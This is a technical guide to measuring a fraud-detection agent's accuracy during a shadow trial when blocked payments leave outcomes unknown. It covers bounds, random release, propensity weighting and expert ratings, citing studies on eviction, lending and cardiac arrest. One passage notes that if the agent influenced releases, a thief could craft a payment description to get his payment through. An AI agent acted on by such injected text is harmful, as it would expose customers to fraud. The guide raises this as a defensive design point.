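In September 2022, a model listed the 100 tenants facing eviction in Allegheny County whom it rated most likely to use homelessness services within a year. The county kept giving rental assistance to applicants on a first-come, first-served basis. By August 2023, 22 of the 100 had used the services. The share had been about 20% in tests on past data, and only about 2% of all tenants facing eviction use these services.

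However, 12 of the 100 had received rental assistance, and 4 of those 12 used homelessness services anyway. The other 8 count as the model's mistakes, though some may have kept their homes only because of the money. Vajiac and colleagues therefore call 22% a lower bound, assuming the assistance works. If it kept all 8 in their homes, the true figure would be 30%.

The trial can't show how many tenants the help kept from becoming homeless. Tenants who received help used the services more often (4 of 12) than those who didn't (18 of 88), but people who apply for help may be in more trouble, and 12 people are too few to judge from. Vajiac and colleagues cite a Chicago study in which people who called when funds were available were 76% less likely to become homeless in the following six months. That exact reduction can't apply here, because if 4 people used the services after a 76% reduction,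 about 17 would have used them without help, and only 12 received it. Vajiac and colleagues were planning a randomised trial to measure the effect.

The most solid result is that 17 people on the list used homelessness services without having asked for or received rental assistance. Assistance couldn't have changed their outcomes, and the existing process had missed them all. Even so, the count depends on what the county records, so a tenant who lost her home and slept in her car would be counted as a false alarm.

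The same thing can happen at the bank without anyone blocking a payment. Suppose the agent flags a transfer as a likely scam, and the live system shows the customer its usual warning. She reads it and cancels the transfer. The database shows no fraud, so the agent's correct flag looks like a mistake.

A correct prediction also doesn't show that acting on it would help. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that organisations should judge predictive systems by their effect on decisions and outcomes, because accurate models sometimes fail to improve either. The tenants most likely to need a shelter may not be the ones a rent payment would help most. An agent might also identify a fraud correctly, but only after the money has gone.

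### Records that go missing

The agent's log is unlikely to contain every payment. Suppose the agent receives 10,000 payments, and the log contains 9,500 of them, of which the agent got 190 wrong, or 2%. If the agent also got 20% of the 500 missing payments wrong, that adds 100 errors, and the true error rate is 290 in 10,000, or 2.9%.

A gap like this is plausible because lost cases are often the hard ones. The agent is more likely to run out of time on a card with a long history or a case that needs many tool calls. The feed drops payments during the busiest minutes, which may be when thieves are testing stolen cards in bulk. An unusually formatted customer message can crash both the agent and the program that writes the log.

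If the bank ignored the missing records, it would be assuming that they resemble the rest. Cronin and Vickers explain that common corrections for verification bias make a similar assumption, that only the first test's result affected which patients had the second. The bank can partly check its assumption because it still has the payment events. It can use the feed's numbering to identify the missing payments, then compare their amounts, merchants and times with those of the logged ones.

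The bank should also find out why each record is missing. If the agent ran out of time, it would have given no decision in live use either, so the bank should count the missing record as a failure. If the agent decided in time but the log store was down, the bank doesn't know whether the decision was right.

Some outcomes also come to light too late to be counted. Many customers notice a fraud only when they read their monthly statement. Suppose the bank closes its analysis after 30 days, and 20 of the 60 frauds that system A flagged among the released payments are discovered later. A's precision then appears to be 40 in 150, or 27%, instead of 40%.

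### Runs that part from reality

An agent may handle a payment in many steps, each of which may depend on an action that never happened. Suppose a customer sends €2,400 to a new payee. The agent proposes emailing her to ask whether she made the transfer, and plans to release or block it depending on her answer. In shadow mode no email goes out, so there is no answer. Meanwhile, the live system releases the transfer.

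The bank can let the agent continue with simulated replies, which shows its whole plan and whether it finishes the task. But once its actions differ from the live system's, the agent is responding to invented events. If the simulated customer always answers promptly and truthfully, the agent will seem better at the task than it is.

Alternatively, the bank can reset the agent to the live state at each step. It records the agent's proposal, then tells the agent what the live system actually did and asks for the next step. The inputs stay real, as they do when a proxy copies a conversation that the live model has continued, but the agent never has to deal with the results of its own mistakes. If it takes the wrong step 5% of the time, a trial with resets shows 95% of steps correct over a ten-step case. Without resets, the agent would complete all ten steps correctly only about 60% of the time,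 assuming its errors are independent. A trial with resets also can't show whether an early mistake would spoil the later steps or whether the agent would notice and correct it.

D'Amour points out that for some decisions, nobody can observe the consequences of an offline system's choice unless the live system made the same one. For an agent, the two systems' choices have to match at every step. If they match 90% of the time at each step, all five choices will match in only 59% of cases after five steps.

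The bank can use both methods and mark the first step where the agent and the live system differ. Up to that step, it can judge a continuous run against real events. Later steps show what the agent intended, but not how well its plan would have worked. Resets are useful for comparing individual decisions late in a case, because few continuous runs get that far without diverging.

Divergence also carries over from one payment to the next, because blocking a card would prevent later payments that still appear in the record. Suppose a thief makes 12 payments with a stolen card, and the live system releases them all. One agent proposes blocking the card at the first payment but misses the other 11. A second agent misses the first payment but proposes a block at each of the rest. Counted by payment, the first agent's recall is 8% and the second's is 92%. In live use, the first agent would have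 stopped all 12 payments, while the second would have let one through. The bank should therefore measure the money lost on each card before the first proposed block, instead of counting flagged payments.

### Agreement with the live system

How often the agent agrees with the live decisions shows how closely it imitates them, not how often it is right. The bank may still be tempted to use agreement as a measure of accuracy, because blocked payments have no outcomes and agreement is easy to calculate for every payment.

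In the earlier example, the live system blocks 600 honest customers. System A agrees with it on 500 blocked payments and 8,850 released ones, or 93.5% of the total. A perfect system, which flags all 490 frauds and nothing else, agrees on only 93.1% because it does not repeat the live system's mistakes. A system that never blocks anything agrees on 90%, more than System B's 89.5%. An exact copy of the live system agrees on 100% but is no improvement.

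Agreement is better evidence when the people deciding are experts. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose that when experts almost always reject a certain kind of case, a model can treat their decision as the true outcome. They consider this reasonable when the experts are knowledgeable, but acknowledge that consistency may instead come from shared misconceptions or biases. The consistency of the bank's fixed rules is no evidence that they are right, because even a wrong rule gives the same answer every time.

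The bank can still use agreement to look for faults in the setup. If agreement falls from 93% to 60% overnight, a data feed has probably changed. Disagreements are also a good place for reviewers to start, provided they judge each payment on its evidence.

### Retraining on selected outcomes

If the bank retrains the agent on recorded outcomes, gaps in the record can introduce faults into the agent. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies repeated retraining when a model's decisions change the people it assesses. Refusing a loan, for example, can affect an applicant's later credit score. Earlier theory showed that, under certain conditions, retraining on the latest data leads to a stable model, one that fits the population its decisions produce. That theory assumed the lender sees everyone's outcome.

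Valdrighi and colleagues prove with a small example that the result can fail when the lender sees outcomes only for accepted applicants. Suppose 90% of applicants belong to one group, 10% belong to another, and all of them would repay. The model has a single weight, between zero and some maximum, which lowers the first group's scores and raises the second's. If the lender saw everyone's outcome, retraining would set the weight to zero. But at any weight above zero, the lender rejects the whole first group and sees only the second group repaying, so retraining pushes the weight to its maximum, as far as possible from the correct value, even though the population never changed.

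They also ran a lending simulation with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, and penalised the model for treating Black and white applicants unequally. Retraining on accepted applicants alone produced a model further from the stable one than their own method did, which assumes a plausible bad case for rejected applicants. A method that reused data from earlier rounds did almost no better than using accepted applicants alone. A standard statistical correction failed completely, perhaps because it relies on every applicant having some chance of acceptance. The simulation doesn't show how large these effects are at a real lender.

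During the shadow trial, the live system chooses which payments get an outcome, so the agent's decisions can't yet affect which outcomes are recorded. Once the agent takes over, its mistakes can remove the evidence needed to correct them. If it wrongly blocks every payment to a new kind of merchant, it will never receive an outcome showing that those payments were legitimate, and retraining will leave the error in place.

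In most of their tests, Valdrighi and colleagues gave their method a constant describing how quickly the chance of repayment changes between similar applicants. A lender with a fixed cutoff for loans can't work out that constant from accepted applicants alone. In another experiment, they estimated it using a small group of applicants whom the simulated lender had accepted at random.

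## Estimating performance when some outcomes are missing

The bank can't recover the missing outcomes by analysing the same logs further, but it can work out how much they could change its conclusions, collect some of them, or make an assumption about the rest. The methods that require the weakest assumptions come first below. Most of the methods need details that the bank can record only when a payment arrives, so it has to set up the logging before the trial begins.

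### What to log for each payment

The interception point already stores the agent's proposal. A separate job should match that proposal with the live decision and, later, with the outcome. It should keep the result where neither the agent nor the analysts can read it:

```
payment event:    70412
inputs:           event format 12; card history as of 14:02:05
shadow decision:  block (proposal 70412-1)
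live decision:    block; score 81; rule set 9
propensity:       0.05
action taken:     released by random draw
outcome:          fraud
outcome date:     9 December
if missing, why:  not missing
```

The propensity is the probability that the bank handles a payment in a way that lets it observe the outcome. It is 1 for a payment that the live system approves, 0 for one that the law requires the bank to block, and 0.05 for any other blocked payment, because the bank releases one in 20 of these at random. The bank should save the propensity at once, like the rest of the record. It should also record the live decision separately from the action taken, or a randomly released payment will look like one that the live system approved.

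A blocked payment, a crashed logger and a dispute that hasn't arrived yet all leave the outcome field empty. The bank needs to record why an outcome is missing so that it can tell these cases apart, and the date of each outcome so that it can judge every payment over the same length of time. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk about fraud detection at the payments company Stripe, Manapat describes engineers training a model on 31 December. They use payments only up to the end of October, which gives cardholders 60 days to notice and dispute a fraud.

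### Bounds without assumptions

The bank can first calculate the best and worst results that the missing outcomes allow. In the earlier example, systems A and B each flagged 60 of the 90 frauds among released payments. Let *a* be the unknown number of frauds among the blocked payments that a system flagged, and *b* the number among those it didn't flag:

```
recall = (60 + a) / (90 + a + b)
```

A flagged 500 of the 1,000 blocked payments, so *a* and *b* can each be anything from 0 to 500. A's recall is lowest (60/590, or 10%) if all the blocked payments it didn't flag were fraudulent and all the ones it flagged were legitimate. It is highest (560/590, or 95%) if the reverse is true. B flagged 100 of the blocked payments, so its recall lies between 60/990 (6%) and 160/190 (84%).

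These ranges hold no matter how many of the blocked payments were fraudulent, as long as the outcomes of the released payments are recorded correctly. They are too wide to rank the two systems, but they can disprove some claims. If a vendor claimed that B catches 90% of all fraud, the bank would know this was impossible.

The bank can learn more by comparing the systems payment by payment than by comparing their ranges. Suppose A flagged every blocked payment that B flagged. A then caught at least as many blocked frauds as B, and the same number of released frauds, so its recall can't be lower than B's.

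The bank can narrow the ranges by assuming a limit on how much the blocked payments differ from the others. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* sets out the general method. The analyst chooses the smallest and largest plausible gap in the chance of fraud between unobserved and observed cases with the same recorded data, then calculates the lowest and highest performance that fit those limits.

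Suppose the bank assumes that blocked payments are 0 to 30 percentage points riskier than released payments with the same flag from the agent. A's recall would then be between 59% and 93%, and B's between 25% and 80%. But B's true recall is 20%, below its range, because the blocked payments it failed to flag were about 40 points riskier than the released ones it failed to flag. The bank could not have learned from its logs that its assumption was wrong, so it needs other evidence to justify the limits it chooses.

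### Releasing some blocked payments at random

The bank can replace the assumption with data by releasing some blocked payments at random. Suppose a program picks 50 of the 1,000 blocked payments at random and lets them through, and 20 turn out to be frauds. Each released payment represents 20 of the 1,000, so the bank estimates that 20 × 20 = 400 of them were frauds. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one random draw to another, is 1,000 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50), or about 70.

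The agents' proposals for the same 50 payments separate A from B. The table shows the result if the sample matches the true proportions:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged among the 50 | 25, including 15 frauds | 5, including 2 frauds |
| Estimated frauds caught | 60 + 15 × 20 = 360 | 60 + 2 × 20 = 100 |
| Estimated recall | 360/490 = 73% | 100/490 = 20% |
| Approximate 95% range | 58–89% | 9–32% |

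Both systems had a recall of 67% on the released payments alone. With 50 more outcomes, the two systems' recall ranges no longer overlap. The sample contains only five of B's flagged payments, so it is too small to rank the systems on precision, estimated at 55% for A and 40% for B. Halving the sampling error would require releasing four times as many payments.

Manapat explains the method with invented figures for a million payments. The model would block 100,000 of them, but the company lets 5,000 of those through, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. At that rate, an estimated 80,000 of the 100,000 are fraudulent. The company also knows of 10,000 frauds that the model missed, so the estimated recall is 80,000/90,000, or 89%.

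#### What random release costs

The 50 releases in the bank's example let about 20 frauds through. If the average fraud is €200, that costs €4,000, and about 30 honest customers can make a payment that the bank would otherwise have refused. The bank may not bear this loss. In the online card fraud that Manapat describes, the merchant has to return the money after the cardholder disputes the charge. A bank that releases suspicious payments for its own research should cover such losses itself.

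Manapat suggests a monthly budget, such as $10,000 of deliberate fraud losses, most of it spent on allowing payments just above the cutoff for blocking. The model's predictions are least certain for those payments, so their outcomes are the most informative. IBM Research (2021) treats the spending as an investment and seeks the acceptance policy with the greatest total benefit over time, after subtracting losses from the bad cases it accepts. On that view, a bank that expects to replace its fraud system next month has less reason to pay for outcomes than one that will keep it for years.

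Repeated attempts can make the releases cost more than planned. If a thief tries a stolen card ten times and each attempt has its own 5% chance of release, the chance that at least one gets through is 40%. The ten outcomes also aren't independent, so they contain less information than ten separate cases. Manapat recommends drawing once for the whole payment session and applying the result to every attempt.

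#### Who may choose the payments

Random release changes live decisions, so it is a live experiment alongside the shadow trial. The live system's owner has to approve the release rate, the spending limit and the kinds of payment to exclude, and be able to stop the releases immediately.

The shadow system must not choose which payments to release. If the agent's proposals affected the odds of release, the agent would have an execution channel, and a thief could write a payment description to get his own payment released. A small program on the live side should make the random selection after the live system has decided. It can use the live system's score but should not have access to the agent's log.

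### Weighting by propensity

The bank may not want to release every blocked payment with the same 5% chance. Stripe made the chance fall as the fraud score rose, to limit its losses on payments that were almost certainly fraudulent. Inverse-propensity weighting corrects for unequal chances by counting each observed payment 1/*e* times, where *e* is its propensity:

```
estimated frauds = sum of (R × Y / e)
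estimated recall = sum of (S × R × Y / e) / sum of (R × Y / e)
```

*R* is 1 if the bank observed the outcome, *Y* is 1 if the payment was fraudulent, and *S* is 1 if the shadow system flagged it. A payment that had a 0.2 chance of being released counts five times, once for itself and four times for similar payments that the bank didn't release.

Manapat works through an example with four observed payments. An honest payment and a fraud had scores below the cutoff of 50, so each has a weight of 1. Above the cutoff, the random draw let through a fraud with a weight of 5 and an honest payment with a weight of 4. The cutoff therefore has a precision of 5/9 (56%) and a recall of 5/6 (83%). If the same records are used to test a cutoff of 62, the honest payment is no longer blocked, so precision rises to 100% while recall stays at 83%. Four payments are far too few for a real estimate, but the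 example shows how random release lets the bank use one set of outcomes to assess A, B and any later version of the agent, as long as it can run that version on the stored inputs.

Large weights make the estimate unstable. A payment released with a chance of 1 in 10,000 counts as 10,000 payments. When Stripe first tracked precision and recall over a rolling 90 days, the figures jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the window. Manapat suggests measuring this instability with the bootstrap, which involves drawing a new set of records from the old one, allowing repeats, and recalculating the estimate about 1,000 times, with a new draw each time. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the estimate is.

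The method fails where the propensity is zero, because no observed payment represents the missing ones. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* therefore requires "strict overlap", a fixed minimum chance of observation for every kind of case. If the bank never releases payments above €5,000, its estimate covers only payments up to €5,000.

#### When the propensity is itself an estimate

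Without random release, the bank would have to estimate propensities from past decisions. For example, if analysts released 70% of held payments with certain recorded data, the bank would use 0.7 for each of those payments. This works only if nothing outside the record affected the decisions. In the earlier example of 100 identical held payments, the analysts had also phoned the customers, so weighting the 6 released frauds by 1/0.7 gives an estimate of about 9 frauds when there were 30.

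Such an adjustment can rarely be checked against the truth. Young, Ngatia and Dillon (2026) were able to check one in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, because a large technology company gave a new feature to some users as an experiment while other users chose to turn it on themselves. The researchers tried to recover the experimental result from the users who had chosen the feature. They found that this was feasible, but only with careful modelling choices. A bank with no experiment for comparison wouldn't know whether it had made the right choices.

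### Doubly robust estimation

Doubly robust estimation adds a model that predicts each payment's chance of fraud, *m*, from the recorded data. It then uses the observed outcomes to correct the model's errors:

```
estimated frauds = sum over all payments of [ m + R × (Y − m) / e ]
```

Suppose the model predicts 350 frauds among the 1,000 blocked payments, including 17.5 among the 50 that the bank released at random. Those 50 contained 20 frauds, 2.5 more than predicted. Because the bank released one in 20 blocked payments, we multiply the difference by 20, which adds 50 to the model's prediction and brings the estimate to 400.

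The name means that, with enough data, the estimate is right if either the propensities or the predictions are right. With random release, the bank knows the propensities exactly, so a poor model can't bias the result. A good model reduces the random error. If it could divide the blocked payments into two halves, one with a 70% chance of fraud and the other with a 10% chance, the standard error would fall from about 70 frauds to about 55.

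If the model is fitted on the same outcomes used to correct it, its errors will look too small. In *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding*, Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova use cross-fitting to prevent this. They divide the data into parts, fit the models on some parts and evaluate them on another, then repeat the process with the parts in different roles.

Double robustness does not protect against decisions made for unrecorded reasons. If the analysts' phone calls decide which payments go through, a propensity model and a fraud model built from the bank's records will both be wrong. Lenders have the same problem with reject inference, which means estimating how refused applicants would have repaid. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) describes lenders doing this by reweighting accepted applicants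 or extrapolating from them. The paper's own method for comparing credit models works only if the recorded data explain the lender's decisions.

### The Begg–Greenes correction

Medical researchers often have a simpler version of the problem, in which a screening test largely determines who gets a definitive one. Begg and Greenes published a correction for this in 1983. The researcher groups patients by screening result, finds the share with the disease among those in each group who had the definitive test, and applies that share to the whole group:

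```
sensitivity = N1 × p1 / (N1 × p1 + N0 × p0)
```

*N1* and *N0* are the numbers of people with positive and negative screening results, and *p1* and *p0* are the shares with the disease among those in each group who got the definitive test. The formula assumes that, among people with the same screening result, having the disease doesn't affect who gets that test. In the earlier example of 500 patients, this calculation lowered the scan's estimated sensitivity from 91% to 57%.

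In a breast cancer study, *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, the correction lowered the estimated sensitivity of a needle test from 97% to 86% but hardly changed the estimated specificity.

*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to three tests. It used data on 403 men who each had an MRI scan, an ultrasound scan and a blood test for prostate cancer. The study advised a biopsy for any man with at least one positive result, and 166 men had a biopsy. Among those 166, MRI had a specificity of 51%. Correcting for the missing biopsies raised it to 79%, because most of the men without a biopsy had tested negative on MRI and probably didn't have cancer. MRI's sensitivity stayed at about 88%.

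The corrected figures depend heavily on one man's biopsy. He was the only one of the 221 men with three negative results to have one, because separate software had found something suspicious on his scan. The biopsy found no significant cancer, so the other 220 were counted as having none either. If it had found significant cancer, the same formula would have counted all 220 as having it, and MRI's estimated sensitivity would have been about 7%. The published 95% range for sensitivity, 69–100%, can't reflect this risk, because resampling can only repeat his negative result. Day and colleagues point out that the method needs some biopsies among men with negative results, and cite advice to choose those men at random.

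Day and colleagues also tried multiple imputation, which fits a model to the men who had biopsies, draws a plausible outcome for every other man, and averages the results of 100 such draws. This also put MRI's specificity at 79%. They take the agreement as support for both methods, but both methods make the same assumption about who gets a biopsy, so the agreement doesn't test that assumption.

The bank would overestimate recall if it treated the agent's flag as the screening result and release as the definitive test. The formula would give A a recall of 89% when the true value is 73%, and B a recall of 75% when the true value is 20%. The assumption fails because the live system decides what to release, and it blocks riskier payments than the agent's flag alone can identify. The correction works after random release. Of the 25 randomly released payments that A flagged, 15 were frauds, so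 the bank applies a rate of 60% to all 500 blocked payments that A flagged and estimates that 300 were frauds, the same result as weighting.

### Using differences between analysts

Analysts block some payments that other analysts would release. If the bank assigns held payments to analysts at random, it can use these differences between analysts instead of releasing some payments at random.

*The Selective Labels Problem* introduced a technique of this kind, called contraction, for bail decisions. Suppose two analysts each receive 1,000 held payments at random. The lenient one releases 900, including 60 frauds, and the strict one releases 700, including 35 frauds. To compare the agent with the strict analyst:

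1. Take the 900 payments that the lenient analyst released, since the bank knows their outcomes.
2. Rank them by the agent's estimate of risk, and remove the 200 riskiest. This leaves 700, the number that the strict analyst released.
3. Count the frauds that remain. If there are 20, the rate is 20 per 1,000 held payments, compared with 35 for the strict analyst.

The agent appears to do better at the same release rate. But the test can't assess release rates above the lenient analyst's 90%. It also treats the 100 payments she blocked as if the agent would block them too. If the agent would release some of them, the bank doesn't know how those would have turned out. Contraction also can't help with payments that a fixed rule blocks before any analyst sees them.

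Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, describe contraction as a heuristic and replace it with a formal analysis. They treat the choice of analyst as an instrumental variable, meaning that it affects whether the bank sees an outcome but is otherwise unrelated to that outcome. This requires that the analysts differ in how much they release, that their assignment is unrelated to fraud among payments with the same recorded data, and that an analyst affects the recorded outcome only through the decision to release. An analyst who also warns customers about scams would break the third condition, because her warning might prevent a fraud.

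With two analysts, the exact estimate of the fraud rate is the difference in released frauds divided by the difference in release rates:

```
(0.060 − 0.035) / (0.90 − 0.70) = 0.125
```

This is the fraud rate in the additional payments that the lenient analyst releases. It equals the rate in all held payments only if those additional payments are typical, and the payments that both analysts would block are probably riskier. Chen and colleagues describe the assumption behind exact estimates as overly strong, and derive bounds that don't need it. In this example, the lenient analyst released 60 frauds and blocked 100 payments that may or may not have been fraudulent, so her 1,000 payments contain between 60 and 160 frauds, a rate of 6% to 16%. With the strict analyst's records alone, the range would be 3.5% to 33.5%.

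A related approach from economics models the decision and the outcome together, and lets unrecorded influences affect both. Khan, Tamer and Yao (2025), in *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models*, offer a version that handles many variables, and test it in simulations and on police data. Their version assumes that the unrecorded influences are independent of the recorded data. This assumption is doubtful at the bank, where analysts may phone customers mainly about payments that already look risky.

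### Asking experts about the missing cases

If the bank can't observe an outcome, it can ask experienced reviewers how likely fraud was. Suppose three reviewers independently rate 200 blocked payments, chosen at random, and their average estimate is 42%. The bank would estimate that 420 of its 1,000 blocked payments were fraudulent. To check the reviewers, it should mix in released payments with known outcomes, without telling them which ones they are. If the reviewers give a group of those payments an average rating of 42% and only 25% were fraudulent, they are too suspicious. Reviewers who are accurate on released payments could be wrong about blocked ones, so their ratings are better evidence if the bank can also check them against a few payments it would normally block but releases at random.

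Having several reviewers rate each case is expensive, and most organisations have only one past decision per case. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) use these single decisions to estimate whether experts would have agreed. They train a model to predict the experts' decisions, then measure how much each expert's past cases influence a given prediction. If the model is confident and its prediction depends on many experts, they infer that the experts agree on that kind of case. They then train a second model on the experts' decisions in those cases and on recorded outcomes in the rest.

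De-Arteaga and colleagues tried this method on data from a child-abuse hotline. Models for such hotlines often predict whether a child will be placed in care, but call workers also look for dangers that a family could overcome with other help. The method significantly improved precision for high-risk cases that placement in care doesn't capture. The researchers add that the data alone can't rule out a bias that the experts share.

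#### Predicting recovery after cardiac arrest

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how differently models can treat cases with missing outcomes. It studied 2,497 coma patients from one centre. When doctors withdraw life support because they expect a poor recovery, the patient dies, and nobody learns whether the patient would have woken up. For 1,429 of the patients, withdrawal of treatment or another fatal event, such as organ failure, had hidden the outcome. Between three and five experts read a summary of each of those cases and estimated the patient's chance of regaining consciousness and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

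Shen and colleagues tested each model separately on the two groups. For patients with known outcomes, they used AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients, and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (lower is better). For the others, they measured the average distance between the model's predictions and the experts' estimates.

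| Model | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Distance from experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network trained on known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderate weight on experts' estimates | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Heavy weight on experts' estimates | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

A hospital could not tell the three models apart by AUC alone, but for patients whose outcomes are unknown, the first model's predictions differ from the experts' estimates by 41 percentage points on average, and the third model's by only 5. The models closer to the experts gave worse probabilities for patients with known outcomes. Of those patients, 68% recovered. Giving each of them a 68% chance of recovery would produce a Brier score of 0.218, and both neural networks that used the experts' estimates scored worse.

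The results don't show which model is right about the patients who died. Shen and colleagues treat the ratings as expert belief, not as true outcomes, and the experts may have shared the pessimism that led the original doctors to stop treatment. The experts also read case summaries, while the models had only nine kinds of early data, such as age and heart rhythm, so some of the difference between the ratings and the predictions may come from information the models lacked. The study's firmest finding is that good performance on patients with known outcomes doesn't guarantee sensible predictions for those with unknown outcomes. Any organisation that uses expert ratings should report results for the two groups separately, as Shen and colleagues do, because a combined score would hide a difference in performance between them.

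### When random release is unacceptable

No hospital may continue or withdraw life support at random to test a model's predictions. Similarly, the bank can't release payments that it is legally required to block, and it shouldn't risk a customer's life savings to improve an estimate.

The bank can sometimes learn the outcome more safely by keeping the payments blocked and phoning a random sample of the customers to ask whether they made them. The answers may be wrong, since a thief may answer the phone or a scam victim may insist that a payment is genuine. The bank can also limit random release to small payments and leave larger ones out of the estimate.

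If neither is possible, the bank can limit what it claims. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that detects structural heart disease from an electrocardiogram. Doctors confirm the disease with an echocardiogram, a more expensive ultrasound scan, so the model's developers know the outcome only for patients who had one. A hospital could use the model only on patients for whom a doctor has already ordered the scan. The test results would then apply, but the model wouldn't find patients whom doctors had missed. The bank could likewise use the agent only to review payments that the existing system is about to release, since the bank knows how well the agent performs on those.

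For wider claims, Joshi and colleagues recommend methods that allow for unrecorded causes, such as sensitivity analysis, which calculates how large a hidden difference would have to be to change the conclusion. If blocked payments are as risky as released ones with the same flag, A's recall is 89% and B's is 75%. If the blocked payments could be up to 10 points riskier, A's recall could be as low as 76% and B's as high as 77%, so the ranking is no longer certain. A bank shouldn't rank the two agents from these logs if it has good reason to think that its fraud system blocks much riskier payments than it releases.

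### Choosing a method and reporting the result

1. Before the trial, choose the measure, the follow-up period and the smallest difference that would affect the decision. Start the logging record on the first day.
2. Calculate the bounds. If they already answer the question, stop there.
3. If they don't, ask the live system's owner to approve a random release. In the example, about 200 releases would reduce the standard error of A's recall from eight percentage points to four.
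4. Analyse the releases with propensity weights, and add a prediction model if it reduces the error.
5. If the owner refuses, check a random sample of blocked cases in another way, or find out whether the bank assigns cases to analysts at random.
6. If there is no randomness to use, adjust for the recorded data or ask experts. Report how large a hidden difference would reverse the conclusion.
7. State the number of missing outcomes, the method, its main assumption, the range of uncertainty and the cases that the estimate doesn't cover.

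After a random release, the bank could report:

> System A caught an estimated 73% of frauds (95% range 58–89%). For this estimate, the bank released 50 of 1,000 blocked payments at random and followed them for 60 days. The estimate excludes payments that the law requires the bank to block.

Without a release or any further assumption, the same trial supports a weaker statement:

System A flagged 67% of the frauds among payments that the live system released. Its recall over all payments is between 10% and 95%, because the bank doesn't know whether 1,000 blocked payments were fraudulent.
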